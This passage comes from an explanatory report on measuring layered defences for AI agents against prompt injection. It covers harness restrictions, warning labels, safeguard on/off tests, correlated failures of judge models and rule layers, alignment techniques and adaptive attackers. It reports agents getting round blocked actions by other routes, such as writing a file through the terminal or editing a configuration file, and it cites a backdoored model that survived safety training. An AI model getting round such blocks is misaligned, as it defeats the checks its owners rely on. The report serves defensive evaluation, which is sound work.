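The models refused more often in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, yet almost twice as many attacks succeeded in Claude Code. Its restrictions blocked at most 27 attacks, no more than one in six of those that reached them. Han ran Claude Code with other companies' models and had to add the channel through which the attacks arrived, so these results don't measure Claude Code as most people use it.

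### Blocked actions and other routes

When blocked, models often tried another way. When Hermes blocked a file write, the model wrote the file through the terminal. When OpenClaw's list of permitted commands stopped a command, the model edited a configuration file. Han concludes that blocking works only when it covers every route to the same result. Similarly, restricting the bookkeeper's bank transfers to a list of payees would give little protection if the agent could also pay by card.

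Han classified each run by how it ended, so a run counts as a success if the program blocked one route and the model then succeeded by another. The restrictions may therefore have blocked much more than 25% of individual calls, but the owner's losses depend on how many attacks a layer stops for good.

Blocking can stop an attack even when the model never refuses. In 20 runs of one attack inside OpenClaw, Kimi K2.7 Code never refused, but none of the runs succeeded, which Han credits to OpenClaw's restrictions. The same attack on the same model succeeded every time in Claude Code.

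The 27% and 25% figures cannot be used in another owner's loss formula. Han chose attacks that would produce a spread of outcomes, because a method for separating four outcomes needs examples of all four. Attacks that the models nearly always refused, or nearly always obeyed, would have given very different totals. Han also kept each attack's procedure fixed and let any agent with a valid login submit any task, whereas an owner could allow only certain logins to be used for requests to run commands.

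Recording also credits only the layer that stopped an attack first, a limitation that better attacks would not fix. Nobody knows how many of the 575 attacks that the models stopped would have been blocked later. If the restrictions had stopped 25% of those, a model that always complied would have allowed about 673 successes instead of 243. But the attacks that models refuse may be easier or harder to block than the ones they obey. Fokou's method avoids this guess by sending harmful calls straight to the boundary.

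Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, followed attacks from one agent to another by putting a unique code in each planted instruction and recording how far the code travelled. In one set-up, the first agent read a poisoned web page and saved a summary, and the second agent acted on the summary. If the second agent did nothing harmful, it may have resisted the instruction or never received it.

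With two Claude models, the code reached the saved summary in none of 40 runs, so these runs did not test whether the second agent would resist it. A small pilot suggested that the Claude models differed in how well they resisted an instruction that another company's model had already copied into a summary. An owner who saw only the result of zero in 40 might have used a Claude model as the second agent and expected the same protection.

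An attack's entry route mattered as much as the stage. DeepSeek's chat model obeyed none of 24 instructions planted in its memory and all 8 planted in tool results, so its overall attack success rate of 25% does not describe either route. Each defence that Wang and Zhang tried failed on at least one route because it did not cover it. For example, a filter on what an agent writes to memory cannot inspect text that an attacker placed there beforehand.

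### Adding and removing a warning label

Han also found a possible reason in the records for why models refused so much more often inside Hermes. When a message came from another agent, Hermes put a label in front of it with instructions to treat it as untrusted, not to follow instructions in it, and not to disclose secrets. OpenClaw's label gave only the message's source, and Claude Code added no label. Because the programs differ in many other ways, Han tested the label's effect by changing only the label in Hermes.

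The test used one attack and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Han replaced the warning on messages with neutral wording, then added warnings to tool descriptions and memories, which Hermes had left unmarked. For the memory test, Han gave the agent the memory of an earlier successful attack.

| Where the warning went | Successes without the warning | Successes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from other agents | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
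| Tool descriptions | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Memories | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In Han's experiment, marking the malicious tool as unaudited cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 0%. Han regards labelling as a layer of its own and the easiest place to reduce risk. But a label works only by getting the model to refuse, so the experiment measured how much labelling improves refusal. Han also found that a model given the same input could refuse in one run and comply in the next.

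With 20 runs in each condition, the effect is too large to be chance, at least for this model and attack. The 95% interval for 19 successes in 20 starts at about 76%, while the interval for none in 20 ends at about 16%. The experiment therefore shows that the label helped a great deal, but it doesn't show that the label made the attack impossible. If the true success rate were 16%, the bookkeeper would still lose about $2.9 million a year on 1,000 fraudulent invoices of $18,000 each.

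The size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Han chose this pairing because it showed the largest gap between Hermes and the other two programs, and the effect would probably have been smaller for a pairing with a smaller gap. Besides removing the word "untrusted", the neutral wording dropped the instruction to keep secrets and described the message as routine, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of marking a source from that of telling the model what to do.

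The larger gap is that the study did not measure usefulness, since all 1,000 runs, including the label tests, were attacks. A model that sees "not audited" in front of every tool may also refuse to use legitimate ones, so a fair comparison with other defences would need the number of ordinary tasks lost.

### Switching safeguards on and off

An on/off test needs only a pair of attack success rates, not a recorder. Anthropic has published several such pairs, mostly in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and later for Opus 4.8. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covers Opus 5.

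| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Chrome extension | Single attempts | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | At least one success by the 200th attempt | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | Single attempts | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| Opus 5, browser | Apparently single attempts when off, scenarios when on | 3.7% | None in 129 scenarios |

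The attacks differ between rows, so the rows don't show progress from one model to the next. Opus 4.8 has a far higher rate without safeguards than the older Opus 4.5. Results also depend on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment with no safeguards, so adding safeguards could not have reduced the number of successful attacks there. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

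The number of attempts can change how effective a safeguard appears. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time without a safeguard and 1% with it. The safeguard stops nine-tenths of single attempts that would have succeeded. But if an attacker can make 100 independent attempts, at least one will almost certainly succeed without the safeguard, and the chance is still 63% with it. The safeguard now prevents only about a third of break-ins. Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios resist every attack in the set, but repeated attempts still reduce the safeguard's benefit. An owner needs the single-attempt rate if an attacker gets one email past the spam filter, and the repeated rate if the attacker can send hundreds.

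An on/off test measures a layer's last-in credit, meaning what it adds to the other defences, so the result changes with the model. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with no safeguards, with its old ones, and with improved ones, measuring each attack success rate over about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The old safeguards reduced the rate from 13.8% to 10.8% with Sonnet 4.5 but only from 8.0% to 7.6% with Opus 4.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The improved safeguards removed 80% to 86% of successful attacks across the four models tested. Most of the gain for Opus 4.5 therefore came from improving the safeguards, which a test comparing only "off" with "on" would not have shown.

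Testing several safeguards together doesn't show how much each one contributed. In the Opus 5 test, turning safeguards on meant using Auto Mode, which includes both the injection probe and the action classifier. Either part might have stopped every attack by itself. To find out, Anthropic would have to run the test with neither part, with each part alone, and with both.

The LlamaFirewall test described earlier did include all four conditions. LlamaFirewall's content classifier, PromptGuard 2, reduced attack success by 10.1 percentage points when added alone, but by only 1.15 points when the run monitor was already working. A reader with results from only the first and last conditions could calculate that the two defences together reduced attack success by 15.85 points, but not either of PromptGuard 2's figures or the Shapley shares that depend on them.

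Several of the newest published figures give only a single rate, not separate rates with a defence layer on and off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production. The model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but it refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model evaluated. Its better resistance to planted instructions therefore can't be used to estimate the miss rate when the user is the attacker.

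*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's robustness scores for the model as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against those hidden in outside content. If robustness is the share of attacks that fail, 2.87% of the hidden injections succeeded. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, a safety company, in which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks. The 2.87% and 2.3% figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different attacks and only Google's allows for repeated attempts. Neither figure shows which layer stopped the attacks that failed.

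On/off tests also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a good safeguard scores about the same on them as a useless one. An evaluator could repeat the test with a weaker model, which would let more attacks reach the safeguard, but those attacks might be cruder than the ones that fool a strong model and therefore easier to catch.

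### How many runs a rare failure needs

As The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 with its safeguards on. How much that proves depends on the number of separate tests. When n independent runs produce no successes, the upper end of the 95% interval that Han uses is

Highest plausible rate ≈ 3.84 / ( n + 3.84 )

| Runs with no success | Highest plausible attack success rate |
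|---|---|
| 20 | 16% |
| 129 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 3,800 | 0.1% |
| 38,000 | 0.01% |

If each of the 129 scenarios counts as one run, the rate with Auto Mode on could still be as high as 2.9%, close to the 3.7% without it. This comparison probably understates Auto Mode's effect. No whole number of scenarios out of 129 gives 3.70%, so that rate must be per attempt, with several attempts per scenario, and the zero successes with Auto Mode on must come from more than 129 attempts. But extra attempts on the same web page are weaker evidence than attempts on new pages.

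Comparing two small rates takes far more runs than bounding one. If a safeguard cuts the attack success rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 23,500 attempts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the bookkeeper, such a safeguard would prevent one $18,000 loss a year, which could easily justify its price even though a test of ordinary size would detect no effect.

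Repeating the same attacks cannot fully replace testing different ones. Running 20 fraudulent invoices 190 times each gives 3,800 runs, but if all 20 contain obvious spelling mistakes, even a perfect score is little evidence about a well-written one. The formula applies only to attacks drawn from the same population as the test, so an evaluator who wants to claim a rate of 0.1% for invoice fraud needs something closer to 3,800 different invoices.

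## Why layers fail together and how to measure it

Suppose the bookkeeper tests a content filter and an action gate on the same 1,000 fraudulent invoices, and each misses 100. Those scores don't show how many invoices get past both layers. If the layers fail independently, about 10 do. If they miss the same 100, the gate stops none of the invoices the filter lets through.

### Common causes and hard cases

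A common-cause failure occurs when several layers fail for one shared reason, such as a flood that stops both of a plant's backup pumps. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling these failures to a 1975 US reactor safety study. The simplest model uses only the beta factor, the share of failures that have a common cause. According to *Beta Factor Model*, a page in the software maker PTC's manual, the model assumes that every component in the group fails whenever the shared cause occurs. It ignores the chance that several fail separately at the same moment. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and the beta factor is one half, the model estimates that 5% of attacks get past both.

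This model suits a cause that is either present or absent, such as a flood or a wrong setting. It is a poorer fit for layers that judge cases, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that variation in difficulty is enough to make failures coincide.

They considered programs that different people write from one specification without communicating. For each input x, θ(x) is the share of all possible programmers whose program would get that input wrong. If we pick two of these programs at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

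Chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The probability that two programs both fail on an input is the square of their average failure probability plus the variance of that probability across inputs. They fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally hard. Programs that rarely fail are still not independent if their failures cluster on a few difficult inputs.

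The same thing can happen with the invoices. Suppose that 80% of them are clumsy forgeries that both layers always catch. The other 20% are well made, and each layer misses half of these, independently of the other. Each layer then misses 10% of all invoices, and both miss a quarter of the well-made ones, which is 5% of the total. That is five times the 1% predicted by multiplying the two miss rates, even though the layers share no fault.

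Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a hypothetical case in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than one hundred-thousandth as often as one program. If the inputs varied modestly in difficulty, the vote would still fail about one-hundredth as often.

Their proof is about an average over random choices, so a particular pair of programs may do better and fail on entirely different inputs. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) uses a version of the formula for two components that may find different cases hard, such as a model that writes code and a tool that checks it. This version replaces the variance with the covariance between the two components' difficulties. If the cases that are hard for one component are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two fail together less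 often than independence predicts. Ghanem credits Littlewood and Miller with showing that deliberately using different methods can in principle produce a negative covariance. This result is the main theoretical reason to combine different kinds of layer instead of two of the same kind.

### Programs written independently

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar echoes justified launching an interceptor missile. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, they ran them on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

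Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities, and they did not think any came from a flaw in the specification. They cautioned that the result might not extend to other problems, and said that redundant programs could still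 be useful, even if less reliable than independence predicts.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used five coding agents and 23 models, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed on the same case 429 times, whereas 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

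That ratio understates how closely the failures matched, because one very unreliable program accounts for about three-quarters of the predicted joint failures. Among the Rust programs, 5 joint failures would be expected if the programs failed independently, but there were 419. Most came from one geometry mistake, in which programs calculated the circle passing through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Changing the programming language did not prevent this mistake. In 81 of the 146 pairs where programs in different languages had both failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

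Ron and colleagues then simulated majority votes among every group of three programs. Average failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases, and 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence yet that the method is useful with coding agents. However, the averages exaggerate the benefit, because one program caused more than half of the failures and voting nearly always overruled it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and at the 95th percentile failures fell only from 429 to 419.

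Any one of an agent's layers can usually stop an attack without a vote from the others, so a shared weakness matters only where every layer has it. The probability of joint failure is still calculated the same way as for layers that vote.

### The joint miss rate of two layers

To measure the overlap, an evaluator has to run both layers on every bad case, including those that the earlier layer would have blocked. The usual summary is φ (phi), the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the cases,

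Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

When φ is 0, the probability that both layers miss is the product of their miss rates. When φ is 1, the layers miss exactly the same cases, which is possible only if their miss rates are equal. When φ is negative, they share fewer misses than they would by chance.

In the earlier example, an agent faced 1,000 attacks a year, each successful attack cost $10,000, and a detector and an action gate each missed 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 10 attacks succeed and the annual loss is $100,000. If half of the attacks that one layer misses also pass the other, 50 succeed and the loss is $500,000. Putting these rates into the formula gives 0.05 = 0.01 + φ × 0.09, so φ is 0.44.

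| φ | Attacks that pass both layers | Yearly loss | Yearly loss with a $1,000 cap | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| 0.44 | 5% | $500,000 | $50,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | 1 |

With the overlap, adding the gate to the detector reduces the loss by $500,000 a year instead of $900,000. The cap still divides the loss by ten in every row, unless something disables it along with the other two layers.

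The last column uses a measure that Yang introduced. It is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each missed the geometric mean, g, of the real layers' miss rates:

Equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

For two layers, g is √(p₁p₂). In the example it is 0.1, and ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.1 is 1.3.

The measure can mislead when one layer is much weaker than the other. Suppose a judge misses 10% of attacks and a rule layer misses 50%, including everything the judge misses. The rule layer then adds nothing, but the formula gives 1.54, the lowest possible score for those two miss rates. A score of 1.6 would therefore be very poor for this pair. If both layers missed 10%, the lowest possible score would be 1, so 1.6 would show some independence.

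### Rules and judges on the same actions

Yang measured the overlap between checks on agents' actions. The test used 1,119 actions, each labelled by whether a system should allow it, warn about it or block it. The miss rates come from the 560 actions labelled "block". Yang ran the 174-pattern rule layer and four judges on all of them. One judge was recorded as GPT-5.5, and the others were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The judges did not see the human-written description of each action, because many descriptions revealed the correct label.

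| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges' figures give a φ of about 0.43, almost the same as in the worked example. An owner who multiplied the judges' miss rates would expect about one-fifth of the losses that occurred.

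The other pairs followed the same pattern. When Yang counted a judge's request for human review as a miss, any two judges were worth about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, with floors of 1.02 to 1.17. The rule layer with one judge was worth about 1.9 to 2.1, with floors of 1.01 to 1.09. All four judges together were worth 1.65 layers, less than the rule layer with any single judge.

Part of the judges' overlap comes from difficulty, as expected from Eckhardt and Lee's proof. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on which layers the score included and how Yang counted requests for review. The rest may come from how the judges work or from difficulty that the score did not capture. Disguised commands do not seem to explain it. Pairs of judges missed encoded or indirect commands together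 less often than plain ones, although no pair had more than three joint misses in this comparison.

The near-perfect result for rules and judges is uncertain because only seven actions in the table got past both layers. The true joint rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang also ran a formal test for independence, and no pair passed it. For the rule layer and the GPT-5.5 judge, the data fit anything from a strong tendency to miss different actions to a strong tendency to miss the same ones. Yang therefore claims only to have detected no correlation.

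The rule layer also had an advantage because its developers had tuned it on 300 of the actions and patched it after seeing some of the next 630. Its miss rate was 52.9% on the other 189, which covered unfamiliar areas such as cloud accounts and databases. Even if its misses were independent of its partner's, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what its partner missed. The unfamiliar set has only 87 actions labelled "block", too few to show whether the rule pairs were more independent than the judge pairs there.

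A harder test used 558 risky shell scripts from another team's data set that every layer had judged. The rules missed 77% of them and the judges missed 60–73%. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. Pairs of two judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Combining different kinds of detection was still better than combining judges, but an owner facing such attacks would get much less benefit from it than the main results suggest. Most of the extra overlap between the rules and the judges again followed the difficulty of the scripts.

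When Yang repeated the main test with fixed model versions, individual miss rates changed a lot. A newer version of Sonnet had missed 95 of the 560 actions, while the older version missed 21. The judges still failed together, and their failures still showed no detectable correlation with those of the rules. An owner can therefore expect the overlap between two kinds of layer to be more stable than either one's miss rate, at least when attackers do not adapt. Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, but a study of seven jailbreak safeguards that also measured correlated failures did.

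### Judges from different companies

One possible remedy is to use judges from different companies. The GPT-5.5 judge paired with an Anthropic judge was worth 1.40 to 1.57 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for two Anthropic judges. But those figures count a request for review as a catch, and GPT-5.5 requested review far more often. When Yang counted these requests as misses, about half of the difference disappeared.

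Yang then added a DeepSeek judge and recorded which model version answered each request. Pairing it with each of the other four judges gave the equivalent of only 1.26 to 1.34 independent layers when requests for review counted as misses. The figure was 1.26 for the pair with GPT-5.5, which is another company's model. Yang concludes that using judges from different companies did not restore independence.

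Yang cites Kim and colleagues, who found that when models from different companies both get a question wrong, they usually give the same wrong answer. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues found models' errors becoming more correlated as the models became more capable. If that holds for judges, a newer judge could catch more attacks on its own but add less when paired with another new judge.

Ghanem suggests that models from different companies may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same public code and documents, or because one trained on another's output. They may also run in the same agent program with the same prompts. Changing the supplier leaves some of these causes in place. Ghanem also describes a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same coding mistakes. A judge model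 with the same habits could approve code that contains those mistakes. Ghanem treats this as a hypothesis, because nobody has yet measured it for models that build, defend and test the same software.

In Patil's design for government chatbots, one of the three layers left out of the simulation requires several models to agree, an idea borrowed from hardware that uses voting among three copies. If those models tend to fail together, as Yang's judges do, adding more will help much less than multiplying their miss rates suggests.

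### A better layer that adds nothing

Yang also measured what each candidate layer adds to a group of three judges. The last column of this table shows how many harmful actions all three judges missed and the candidate stopped, totalled over the four possible groups. Requests for review count as misses.

| Layer added | Miss rate alone | Extra actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
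| Rule layer with extra cloud rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A separate list of 50 text patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra cloud rules made the rule layer a fifth better on its own but did not improve the full stack. On the unfamiliar set, where the rules had most of their effect, all four judges already caught every action the rules newly blocked. The list of 50 patterns missed most harmful actions, but it stopped a few that got past all three judges.

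The rule layer and a judge have similar miss rates, yet the rule layer stopped about four times as many additional actions. An owner choosing by miss rate alone would see little difference and might even prefer the judge. The cloud rules are only one example, and other new rules might well catch attacks that judges miss. An owner can find out by collecting the attacks that get past the current stack and running the candidate on them.

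If the judges were temporarily unavailable, the cloud rules would stop attacks that nothing else was checking for. Yang's test could not show this benefit because every judge was always running.

### How to count a request for review

The GPT-5.5 judge answered "review" on 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while each of the other judges did so on 2 to 17. A "review" has the same effect as a block if a person always refuses the action, but the action goes ahead if nobody is there or the person approves it. Yang calculated every result both ways, and only these five conclusions depended on the choice.

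| Result | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its φ with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Harmful actions it adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Layers it is worth with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Comparisons in which a rule layer with a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

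In each case, counting a review as a catch favoured the judge that asked for more reviews. The change in scoring alone moved that judge from most accurate to ordinary. The last row covers only the set of 630 actions. On the unfamiliar set, the rule layer with a judge came out ahead in at most one of the 12 comparisons, so Yang withdrew the claim that this combination is generally better.

A real office probably falls between these extremes, so it is better to treat the reviewer as another layer with their own miss rate. If the reviewer refused 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, they would stop about 6 of the 47 actions and let the other 41 through. The GPT-5.5 judge's effective miss rate would then be about 8.7%, close to the rate when every review is counted as a miss.

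### What detection and containment can share

Both kinds of layer in Yang's study work by recognising bad actions, so the study does not measure how often detection and true containment fail together. Yang looked for such a measurement in the papers on CaMeL, FIDES, Progent and Fokou's system and found none.

There is good reason to expect less overlap between detection and containment failures, because a case that is hard to recognise is not necessarily hard to contain. For example, an email that deceives a judge still cannot change a payee list held at the bank. But detection and containment can still fail together if one fault disables both. The NRC looks for such faults in nuclear plants by grouping components that share, for example, a manufacturer, maintenance or environment. An agent's owner can similarly list what the detection and containment layers share.

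| What the layers share | How a judge and a payee list could fail together |
|---|---|
| Configuration | One wrong setting turns both off, or a new payment tool bypasses both |
| Operator | Someone tired of interruptions disables both, or a thief uses one stolen password to do so |
| Host | Code that escapes the sandbox stops the judge and edits the list on the same machine |
| Checking program | Both checks run inside one program, which lets calls through when it crashes |
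| Records | Both rely on a supplier database that the agent can edit |
| Instructions | The owner mistakenly authorises a fraudulent supplier in the policy that both follow |

Ghanem describes the last kind of failure more generally. If the written requirement is wrong, a system can pass every check against it and still do the wrong thing, so someone has to check the requirement itself.

Even a rare shared fault can account for most of the loss. Suppose the judge misses 10% of attacks and the payee list independently lets through 1%. About one of the 1,000 yearly attacks gets past both and costs $10,000. Now suppose a faulty update disables both for 1% of the year (just under four days). About 10 more attacks succeed, and the yearly loss rises to about $110,000. Halving the judge's miss rate would save only about $5,000, while noticing the fault after one day would save more than $70,000.

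An evaluator who attacks only correctly configured layers would not find this problem. The measured φ could be zero even though one administrator's mistake could disable every layer. To test for shared faults, the evaluator has to cause them on purpose in a test copy, for example by changing a setting, stopping the checking program or taking over the administrator's account, and then see which layers still work. Knight and Leveson make a similar point about hardware designers, who search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them rather than relying on chance to keep components from failing alike.

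For the bookkeeper, the most useful change might be to keep the payee list and spending cap at the bank, and to run the judge on the company's own server. Different people should also control the bank settings and the judge.

### Shared failures among alignment techniques

The model's own refusal depends on alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model behave as intended. Dung and Mai ask whether these techniques would fail together too. They compare seven techniques and consider seven conditions in which a technique might fail. The techniques include training on human ratings, training on ratings from another AI, debates between AIs before a human judge, and direct changes to a model's internal representations.

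A condition that affects many techniques is more worrying than one that affects only one. If lies are as persuasive as the truth, debate may fail while the other techniques still work. But if developers refuse to accept slower or less capable systems for safety, they may abandon every costly technique at once. A sudden jump in AI abilities could also defeat several techniques that worked on weaker systems.

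Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes but also differ noticeably. Their analysis is theoretical and gives no φ for any pair of techniques. Two techniques can share a weakness and still fail at different times. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove it, so joint failure is possible, but the experiment does not measure how common it is.

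They argue from this that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if its failures are less correlated with those of the others. Comparing joint failure rates shows when this is right. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. Adding a second that also fails 10% of the time, but shares half of its failures with the first, leaves a joint failure rate of 5%. Adding an independent technique that fails 30% of the time instead leaves 3%.

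That calculation assumes that developers can use both techniques at once. Training on ratings and changing internal representations both fit the usual way of building models. The form of debate that Dung and Mai consider assumes that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, whereas most current models learn their abilities first. Scientist AI, the most different option they consider, is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals, and it would need a new design and training method. Developers might therefore have to keep some of the least correlated techniques as replacements in case the present approach fails, instead of adding them as layers.

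## What an attacker who adapts does to the comparison

Yang tested every layer on a fixed list of harmful actions, and most of the other tests described so far also used fixed attacks. If a filter blocks a real fraudster's email, the fraudster can rewrite it and try again.

A layer's miss rate depends on the cases it faces, and the fraudster chooses those cases. Suppose the bookkeeper's filter misses one in ten of the emails in a test set. A fraudster who can try drafts against a copy of the filter needs about ten, on average, to find one that passes. The fraudster can then send that email to every company that uses the filter. The filter's miss rate on that email is 100%, although nobody has changed the filter. Security researchers call an attacker adaptive if the attacker knows the defences and keeps changing the attack until it passes them.

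### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack it expected to work best. Software generated some of the attacks, scoring each result and revising the attack. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

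| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording added to the model's prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training the model on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

One of the trained models had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The filters included versions of PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, which Liu also tested. Of the filters, adaptive attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard, at 71%.

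These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's own test procedure, and some of the tests involved jailbreaks of chat models rather than attacks on agents. The attackers also had advantages that many real ones lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after each try. The study shows that the defences can be broken, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be for a real attacker to break them.

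An owner therefore needs a separate miss rate for each kind of attacker. Suppose 990 of the bookkeeper's 1,000 yearly attacks are mass mailings, of which the filter misses 1%, and the other ten come from thieves who adapt and succeed 90% of the time. Those ten attacks cause nine losses, almost as many as the 990 mailings, which cause about ten.

All 12 defences are designed to make a model or a filter recognise or resist an attack, so the study provides no direct evidence about containment. Nasr and colleagues attacked the defences one at a time. They add that their attacks kept working when they combined several filters, but their main results include no success rate for a combination.

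### How much the attacker's effort matters

Later tests have also found that fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, though not always by as much. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which tested agents built on a small Qwen model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average and the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On a Llama model the gap was 11.5 points. Some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, let through up to 50% of adaptive ones.

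Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks collected in a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker had to make the target model call a specific tool unrelated to the user's task.

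| Model under attack | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |

The weaker attacker used Gemini 3.8 Flash and the stronger one used Gemini 4 Argon. The attack success rate against Argon itself was 0%, 13% or 34%, depending on the attacker and the number of attempts.

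These figures cover only the model layer, because the team switched off Google's protections outside the model. They may overstate the danger of any single action, because the target calls were harmless, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring task, and a model might have refused a harmful one. However, Kurakin and colleagues point out that an attacker could combine harmless calls into ransomware that lists files, encrypts them and deletes the originals.

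A short test may not distinguish a model that resists attack from one that only takes longer to break. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker trying to extract a secret. The attacker did the most damage to Gemini and GPT-5.4 within 10 rounds but needed 300 rounds to do the most damage to Claude. According to the paper, tests of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can greatly overestimate a defence. Even 100 rounds would have been too few to find the worst result for Claude.

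The same study offers some support for stacking defences. Each defence that relied on a model allowed leaks with a severity of at least 0.9, on a scale where 1 is full disclosure. A stack of them still leaked, but the worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10.

The attacker also needs a system to practise on. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition in which attacks transferred poorly between open models and the leading commercial ones. A thief who can't query the bookkeeper's own system, or a close copy, may therefore do worse than these tests suggest.

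### Three measures of a stack under attack

Adaptation also complicates φ, the correlation between two layers' misses. If the attacker writes different attacks for each layer, the two layers never see the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse:

1. Whether the same goals are reachable past each layer when the attacker tailors a separate attack to each.
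2. Whether two layers fail on the same input.
3. How often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack.

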